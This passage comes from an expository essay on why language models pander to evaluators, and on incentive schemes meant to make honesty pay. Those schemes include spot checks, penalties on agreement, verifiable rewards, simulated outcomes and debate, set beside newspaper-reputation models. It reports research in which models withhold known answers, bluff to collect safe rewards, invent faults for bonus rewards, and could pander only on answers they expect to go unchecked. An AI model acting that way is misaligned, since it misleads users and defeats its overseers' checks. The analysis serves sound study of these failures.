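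Some of the detailed results should be treated with caution. There were only 35 expert questions, and the paper gives conflicting results for them. Its main text says doing the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular rule was right 80 per cent of the time, while an appendix says the rule itself produced large gains. On the common-sense questions, one model's individual answers were right 62.5 per cent of the time, but its majority answers only 38.9 per cent. That gap would require many narrow majorities for the wrong answer, yet the most common answer hardly ever changed when the researchers sampled again with a different amount of randomness. The broader finding is more believable, since Kohli's nine AI judges were also worth only about two independent ones.

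### Hiding the evaluator's view

In the tank-wall example, the worker had reason to pander only once he picked up a hint of his manager's estimate. If she keeps her estimate to herself, he does best by reporting honestly.

The same is true of yes/no questions. Suppose an evaluator leans towards the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and an answerer has no information about which way she leans on a particular question. If the answerer is 90 per cent sure that a bacterium causes ulcers, the probability that she believes this too is

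0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The honest answer is then also the answerer's best guess at her belief, so the answerer has no reason to pander even though nobody has verified anything. This is another counterexample to the bolder conclusion.

Hiding the evaluator's belief from the answerer works less well if the answerer can guess it. An answerer that knows most people blame stress for ulcers can blame stress without knowing anything about this evaluator. Suppose 80 per cent of evaluators blame stress and the rest blame a bacterium, and all of them score agreeing answers 0.97 and dissenting answers 0.69, as in the earlier example. Blaming stress then earns 0.17 more on average than blaming the bacterium. If the answerer knew that its evaluator blamed stress, the difference would be 0.28. Hiding her belief therefore protects well against pandering to unusual mistakes, but less well against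 pandering to common ones.

Users can do something similar with a chatbot by asking "Does stress cause ulcers?" instead of saying they are sure it does. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, Dubois and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a user's assertion as a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A user who can't remove her view from the question, for example because she wants comments on her own essay, could present the essay as someone else's. Other researchers found that describing a view in the third person also helped.

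If the user's view is hidden, the answerer can't explain where she went wrong. Hiding it also doesn't change what gets rewarded, so a neutral question won't undo what a model has already learned from its raters, such as that stress is the popular answer.

### Penalising agreement with false views

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward after the raters have made their choices, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false view. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than it was in the base model.

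In the ulcer example, a reward gap of 1.39 raised agreement from 30 to 63 per cent at strength 1. A penalty of the same size would keep agreement at 30 per cent, so the model would still repeat the misconception as often as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet this limit, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from its raters.

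The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false view, so someone has to know that the view is false. Applying it to every prompt would also punish agreement with users who are right. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, a penalty of 1.39 on every agreeing answer would cancel the ten-point gain in accuracy that the model got from its raters.

The proposal therefore relies partly on verification, though developers may not have to verify every answer. They could calculate one penalty from questions with settled answers and hope that the model also learns not to agree with false views on other subjects. This might well correct a general habit of siding with the user. It is less likely to help if the model agrees because it shares the user's mistaken belief.

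The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Developers could use an AI judge or train a classifier, but users often only imply their views, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. A model trained against a faulty detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and used the adjusted reward to choose the best of several answers. This reduced sycophancy.

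### Withheld answers and unknown answers

The SmolLM3 experiment and *Consensus is Not Verification* can both be right because they dealt largely with different problems. In the SmolLM3 experiment, the main problem was that the model knew answers but withheld them. It could answer most of the questions when no user had expressed an opinion, so a better incentive could bring those answers out. *Consensus is Not Verification* included questions about later events. No model knew what would happen, so a vote could not uncover the answer.

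The bolder conclusion is too strong when an answerer withholds what it knows, because peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum can make honesty an equilibrium without anyone checking the answer. They drop the argument's second premise, since the evaluator no longer scores an answer by how probable she thinks it is. In practice, they still rely on the answerers not all giving the answer she believes. A language model's 64 responses all come from the same model and the same prompt, which includes the user's opinion, so they could easily all copy that opinion. The Bayesian Truth Serum would then score every response zero, and training would not change the model's behaviour.

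When nobody knows the answer, even a perfect incentive for honesty only leads people to report their mistaken beliefs. Doctors in the 1970s who sincerely blamed stress for ulcers would have had no reason to say anything else under any of these scoring methods.

If a tenth of those doctors had learned the answer from new research and realised that most of their colleagues had not, the Surprisingly Popular rule might have picked out their answer, as it did with Harrisburg. But a mistaken minority can produce the same pattern. Suppose 5 per cent of people believe the earth is flat and expect 10 per cent to agree with them, while everyone else expects only 1 per cent to believe it. The average prediction is about 1.5 per cent, less than the actual 5 per cent, so the rule selects "flat". The theory excludes this case by assuming that people's predictions about each other are unbiased. The average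 prediction is wrong in both examples, though, so an evaluator who sees only the reports can't tell whether the minority is right.

When a model blames stress, the evaluator may not know whether it is pandering or sincerely mistaken. She can ask the same question with and without her opinion, and if the answer changes, her opinion probably influenced it. She learns less from an answer that stays the same, because the model may believe it or may have learned in training that most people do.

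## How much checking is needed to make honesty pay

Checking a chatbot's answers makes pandering less rewarding. Asking it the same question with and without your opinion may reveal that it panders, but doesn't reduce the reward for doing so. An evaluator with limited time will therefore want to know how many answers she has to check.

### A threshold for honesty

The calculation below extends the earlier formulas and doesn't come from a published model. Suppose the evaluator checks a random share v of answers. A checked answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and an unchecked answer earns her credence that it is correct. The answerer has a best answer that contradicts her view and gives it probability b of being correct.

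When she doesn't check, dissenting costs the answerer the score gap, g. When she does, dissenting earns b on average and agreeing earns 1 − b, so dissenting gains 2b − 1. Honesty pays at least as well as pandering if

v(2b − 1) ≥ (1 − v)g,

which we can rearrange as

v ≥ g / (g + 2b − 1).

In the earlier example, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, the score gap was 0.28. An answerer that is 90 per cent sure of its dissenting answer will then give it if the evaluator checks at least 26 per cent of answers. If it is only 60 per cent sure, she has to check 58 per cent, because each check has a 40 per cent chance of going against it. She can check less often if she gives checked answers more weight. If they count ten times as much as unchecked ones, the 26 per cent threshold falls to about 3 per cent.

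| Score gap (g) | Threshold at b = 0.6 | Threshold at b = 0.9 | Threshold at b = 0.9, tenfold stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 17% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.28 | 58% | 26% | 3% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 43% | 7% |

The answerer's confidence should reflect everything it knows, including what the evaluator thinks. An answerer that is 90 per cent accurate and treats her 80 per cent confidence as evidence should be only 69 per cent sure when it disagrees with her, which makes the threshold 42 per cent. If b is below one half, the answerer's honest answer is to agree with her.

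Checking fewer answers than the threshold requires still helps if the evaluator expects pandering and adjusts her scores. At 80 per cent confidence, expecting pandering is not enough to limit it. But once she checks more than 12 per cent of answers, an answerer that is 90 per cent sure will give some of its contrary answers. If she checks 20 per cent, it conceals about 40 per cent of them, and if she checks 26 per cent, it conceals none.

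The checks also have to be accurate. If one check in ten gives the wrong verdict at random, the threshold rises from 26 to 30 per cent. If the checker consults the same textbook that misled the evaluator, no amount of checking will help, because the checks will reward the same mistake.

The formula fails if the answerer can tell which answers she will check, because it can then be honest on those and pander on the rest, however large v is. This seriously limits the formula's use for language models, which can easily distinguish a request for a computer program from a request for an opinion about an essay.

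### Newspapers whose readers may learn the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro find a similar threshold when readers have some chance of learning the truth after reading a newspaper's report. Above a certain probability, always less than 1, an ordinary newspaper reports all its information honestly. Below it, the newspaper suppresses some information that contradicts readers' expectations, but less as the truth becomes more likely to emerge. A newspaper that tells readers what they expect risks its whole reputation, because a report that turns out to be false proves that the newspaper isn't a perfect source.

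In the earlier example, the reader was 65 per cent confident and the newspaper's information was right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that perfect newspapers are very rare and that a newspaper's profits rise in proportion to its reputation. If the newspaper had no opinion before it investigated, it will be honest once readers have about a 39 per cent chance of learning the truth. If it started out sharing the reader's belief, contrary information leaves it only 56 per cent sure that she is wrong, so the threshold rises to about 69 per cent.

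Rival newspapers can raise the chance that readers learn the truth. In the model, one newspaper publishes a story first, and the others then find out what happened and publish their own reports. Independent rivals report the truth to protect their reputations. As the number of rivals grows, more readers see a correction, and with enough rivals the first newspaper stops distorting its reports.

This doesn't work if one company owns all the newspapers and readers judge them together, however many newspapers there are. A contradiction between them would prove that the company isn't a perfect source, so its other newspapers confirm the first report whether or not it is true.

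Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* illustrates the value of independence with a 2004 CBS News report on George W. Bush's military service, which relied on documents that later seemed to be forgeries. CBS apologised, and four employees eventually lost their jobs. Shapiro suggests this might not have happened if CBS had owned every other outlet.

If two groups of readers hold opposite beliefs, competing newspapers may also divide the audience, each slanting its reports toward one group's beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can be an equilibrium, but so can honest reporting. A high enough chance of later verification makes newspapers honest even when they serve separate groups.

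Gentzkow and Shapiro cite weather forecasts as evidence that verification matters. When forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. But people also plan their days around the weather, so they may care more about accuracy in forecasts than in political news.

Sports predictions help address this objection, because fans have strong feelings and most have little at stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied the *New York Times* sports editors' predictions for American football games from 1994 to 2000. After allowing for the betting odds, they found no general favouritism towards the two New York teams. The editors picked the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often. This fits the model, but to know whether the prospect of verification kept the editors honest, we would need to see them predict games whose results stayed secret.

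Gentzkow and Shapiro's evidence on competition comes from 74 television stations in 58 American markets before the 2000 election. They measured how unequally local news divided speaking time between Bush and Gore. The imbalance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for each additional station broadcasting news in a market, and this result held after they controlled for region, population and income. However, equal time is a poor measure of honesty, and markets with more stations may differ in other ways.

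### When only dissent attracts a check

So far, the evaluator has chosen which answers to check without regard to what they say. In practice, people look harder at answers they don't like, and this can defeat the purpose of checking. In the example with a score gap of 0.28, an unchecked agreeing answer earns 0.97. A dissenting answer that the answerer is 90 per cent sure of earns 0.90 on average if the evaluator checks it. So if she checks every dissenting answer but no agreeing ones, the answerer still scores higher by agreeing.

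The evaluator could make honesty the better strategy for the answerer by checking about a third of the agreeing answers and none of the dissenting ones, because the answerer would then risk being caught in a false agreement. Alternatively, the evaluator could check every dissenting answer and give a reward slightly above 1.08 for each correct one, since 0.9 times 1.08 is about 0.97.

In *Media silence, feedback power and reputation*, Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2014) model a newspaper that has evidence of a corruption scandal. If the newspaper publishes the story, an investigation may follow and show whether the story was true, but nobody finds out if it prints something routine instead.

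Suppose a scandal is as likely as not, and readers think the newspaper is equally likely to be perfect or ordinary. They expect it to report honestly, and they know that an ordinary newspaper's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. If an ordinary newspaper stays silent, readers give it a 50 per cent chance of being perfect. If it publishes and an investigation follows, there is a 70 per cent chance that this figure rises to 59 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it falls to zero. On average, publishing lowers the figure to 41 per cent, so an ordinary newspaper would rather stay silent.

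More verification therefore makes this newspaper less honest. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez find that the newspaper suppresses more stories when publishing them is more likely to lead to an investigation, and when it has more reputation to lose. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the truth may come out whatever the newspaper prints, so it cannot protect itself by suppressing a story.

Competition partly solves the problem, since a rival may expose a scandal that the first newspaper ignored. In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model, this makes newspapers with good information more honest, but those with poor information still prefer silence.

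### Spot checks and a flat rate

An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing at random which answers to check. She still has to decide how to reward the answers she doesn't check. Peer prediction, which scores each report by its relation to other people's reports, might seem a good way to make a few checks more useful.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that an evaluator should give a fixed reward for the answers she doesn't check, instead of rewarding agreement. Their main example is a class in which students grade one another's essays. Careful grading takes effort, while anyone can see an essay's length at a glance. If students earn points based on how their grades relate to other students' grades, they may all grade by length. The paper proves that without detailed advance knowledge of the students' information,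 no peer-prediction method can always make honest grading the most rewarding equilibrium.

In their alternative, teaching assistants grade a random share of the essays. Students earn points on those essays according to how well they match the assistants' grades, and a fixed number of points on all the others. The smallest share that makes careful grading worthwhile is

cost of careful grading / extra reward it earns on a checked essay.

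If a student would give up 0.05 points per essay to avoid grading carefully, and careful grading earns 0.5 extra points on each essay the assistants also grade, the assistants need to grade 10 per cent of the essays to make honesty each student's best choice, whatever the others do.

For every peer prediction method Gao and colleagues examined, combining it with spot checks required at least as many checks as combining a flat rate with spot checks. When everybody else grades by length, peer prediction gives a student a reason to do the same, and the spot checks have to outweigh that incentive, which a flat rate doesn't create.

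The comparison requires peer prediction to make honesty at least as rewarding for everyone as any other equilibrium, which is a high standard. Making honesty just one of several equilibria may take no checks at all. Gao and colleagues assume that points cost nothing to award, and they leave out Prelec's original Bayesian Truth Serum because it needs an unlimited number of respondents.

A flat rate for unchecked answers reduces the score gap in our threshold to zero, so any amount of random checking removes the incentive to pander. More checking is needed only to reward effort. This scheme works like Prendergast's fixed salary with a bonus for answers that prove correct. But it discards what the evaluator knows about the answers she doesn't check, and every answer must still have some chance of being checked.

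### Rewards from tests and proofs

Developers can check some of a language model's answers automatically, by running a program on test cases or passing a proof to a proof checker. Training a model with rewards based on these checks is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some checks can show that an answer is wrong but can't prove that it's right. For example, a program that passes a set of tests may still have a bug.

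Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns from this kind of reward. They showed models a Python function and asked whether it was correct. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward only if it supplied an input on which the function failed. The answer "correct" earned a smaller reward without any check, so a model could call a buggy function correct and collect the smaller reward every time.

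The payoff ratio predicts whether a model stays honest. It is the reward for a proven bug times the model's success rate at proving one, divided by the reward for saying "correct". If the ratio is above 1, honest attempts earn more than bluffs on average. We made the same comparison earlier between 0.9 times 1.08 and 0.97.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on small models in seven conditions. Besides the Python tasks, they used logic puzzles and school mathematics problems on which the model could earn a safe reward by saying "I don't know". They counted a training run as collapsed if it ended with honesty at 20 per cent or less, and no run with a payoff ratio above 1 collapsed.

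In six conditions, they found one ratio at which every run collapsed and a higher one at which every run stayed honest. In four of these, the lower ratio was below 1 and the higher was above it, though for the Python models they were as far apart as 0.95 and 2. In the other two conditions, runs stayed honest at ratios slightly below 1.

Honesty could survive even when the payoff ratio started below 1, because training made the models better at proving their answers. Bluffing earned more reward at first, but honesty came to earn more if a model's success rate rose quickly enough. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that gave the reward as often as the untrained model succeeded. They compared nine pairs of runs that started with ratios below 1. With real checks, honesty survived in five runs, collapsed in two and ended in between in the other two. With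 the lottery, it collapsed in all nine.

A reward for proven bugs can also be too large. At a payoff ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the two Python models recognised as correct fell during training, from 80 to 45 per cent for one model and from 74 to 52 per cent for the other. They had learned to find fault with good programs to earn the reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it once the model has become better at proving its answers. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67 per cent honest at a ratio where the same model, trained without the generous phase, fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered only to between 20 and 47. (Both ratios use the model's original success rate.)

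They could also still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle using the internal activity of models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles. The models still encoded the difference but had stopped reporting it, which is the situation where better incentives should help most.

### Waiting for the consequences

Many answers that an evaluator can't check today will have visible consequences later. A shopper can't tell whether a chatbot has described a television accurately, but she will find out when it arrives. Waiting for such outcomes would slow training, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them.

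Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the outcomes instead. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who can't see the products' features. Ordinary preference training rewards the chatbot for how satisfied the customer is at the end of the conversation. In their method, the evaluator rates the advice only after another language model has simulated what the customer buys and whether it meets her needs. Simulated customers supply the ratings for training.

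The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

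People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots before they learned the outcome. An evaluator who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave much better advice.

Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the chatbot's own model simulates the outcomes. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by raising her hopes. This removes a reason to mislead her, but it doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. A simulator trained on 1970s medical textbooks would predict that ulcer patients recover once they avoid stress, and training would reward the chatbot for recommending that they avoid it. The shopping experiment avoided this problem because the researchers specified the products' features, so they knew whether each purchase met the customer's needs.

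### Checking a step instead of an answer

Even when nobody can check a whole answer, an evaluator may be able to check part of the argument for it. In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and the evaluator decides which made the better case. In AI critique, one system looks for flaws in another's answer. Both methods are meant to point the evaluator to a part she can check.

Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and one is false. An evaluator with time to check one step at random will find the mistake 1 per cent of the time. If an opponent knows where the mistake is and points to it, the evaluator can use her one check on that step.

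The ulcer rater can't judge the biology, but a debate might depend on whether ulcers returned less often in patients who took antibiotics. She could check that in a few minutes if her employer let her look up a clinical trial. If the debate depended on whether the trial's patients were typical, she would have to rely on her prior beliefs again, and the score gap would return. A debater that knew her beliefs could steer the argument towards such a question.

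The opponent also has to notice the mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models tend to make the same errors, so the opponent may share the mistaken belief and fail to challenge it. Training the opponent to win rewards it for exposing the mistakes it notices, but it may also invent some. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the same risk with newspapers that want to damage a rival. Such a newspaper has a reason to lie if readers can't verify its accusations, but if they can, its hostility makes it more likely to expose real errors.

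### Does honesty carry over to questions nobody can check?

None of these methods will be able to check the answers to some questions, such as whether a poem is moving or a moral view is right. For these questions v is zero, and the threshold formula predicts that an answerer that knows this will pander. But a language model doesn't learn a separate policy for each question. Training on checkable questions also changes how it answers others, so it might acquire a general habit of honesty.

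It might also acquire the cruder habit of giving the same answer every time. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on buggy programs, it soon called every correct program buggy as well, although it had recognised 80 per cent of them as correct before. The training carried over to other programs as a tendency to say "buggy".

Liang and colleagues offer some evidence that honesty can carry over beyond the setting in which a model is trained. They trained a model only on shopping conversations and gave it general tests. Its sycophancy score was 66.7 per cent, compared with 68.5 before training and 70.0 after training on immediate ratings. Its average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50. The improvement in sycophancy is small, and many of the test questions have answers that someone can check, so the results only partly address the problem.

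Evidence in the other direction comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, who measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, went through a stage of RLVR after preference training:

| Sycophantic behaviour | OLMo 3, before and after RLVR | Tülu 3, before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 63.8% → 67.9% | 45.1% → 45.7% |
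| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 81.8% → 93.5% | 92.0% → 93.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9% → 86.8% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

If rewards for correct answers produced a general habit of honesty, we would expect these figures to fall. Five of the six rose, though mostly by very little. The largest increase was in agreement with opinions, which are the hardest to check. The results count against a large automatic benefit, but they don't show that checkable rewards make models more sycophantic, because Yang and colleagues set out to study preference training and did not isolate the effect of RLVR.

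Their main finding was that the models were already sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers, before preference training began. The models' sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Some of the example answers may reflect what earlier evaluators liked, but a developer who removed every incentive to pander from the later stages could still be left with a sycophantic model.

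Sycophancy may also consist of several habits that respond differently to training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even the models trained only to predict text were influenced by a claim in the question, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every version with further training changed its answers more often.

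Deferring to an opinion in the question can be a reasonable use of testimony, while giving up an answer after an objection looks more like compliance. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Checkable rewards might teach a model to resist such objections without changing how much it defers to an opinion in the question, and a single sycophancy score could miss that partial success.

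To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model on evaluators' ratings, but also reward one of them for correct answers to checkable questions. They would then compare the two on a different kind of question, which the researchers could check but the evaluators couldn't. Forecasts would work well, because the evaluators could rate their plausibility immediately and the researchers could score them after the events. The test should focus on cases where most evaluators expect the wrong outcome, since an honest model and a pandering one will often give the same answer in other cases.

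If the additional rewards made the model more accurate in those cases, honesty would have carried over to questions its evaluators couldn't check. We would still have to infer how it behaves on questions nobody can ever check, and a model that can recognise those questions may treat them differently.
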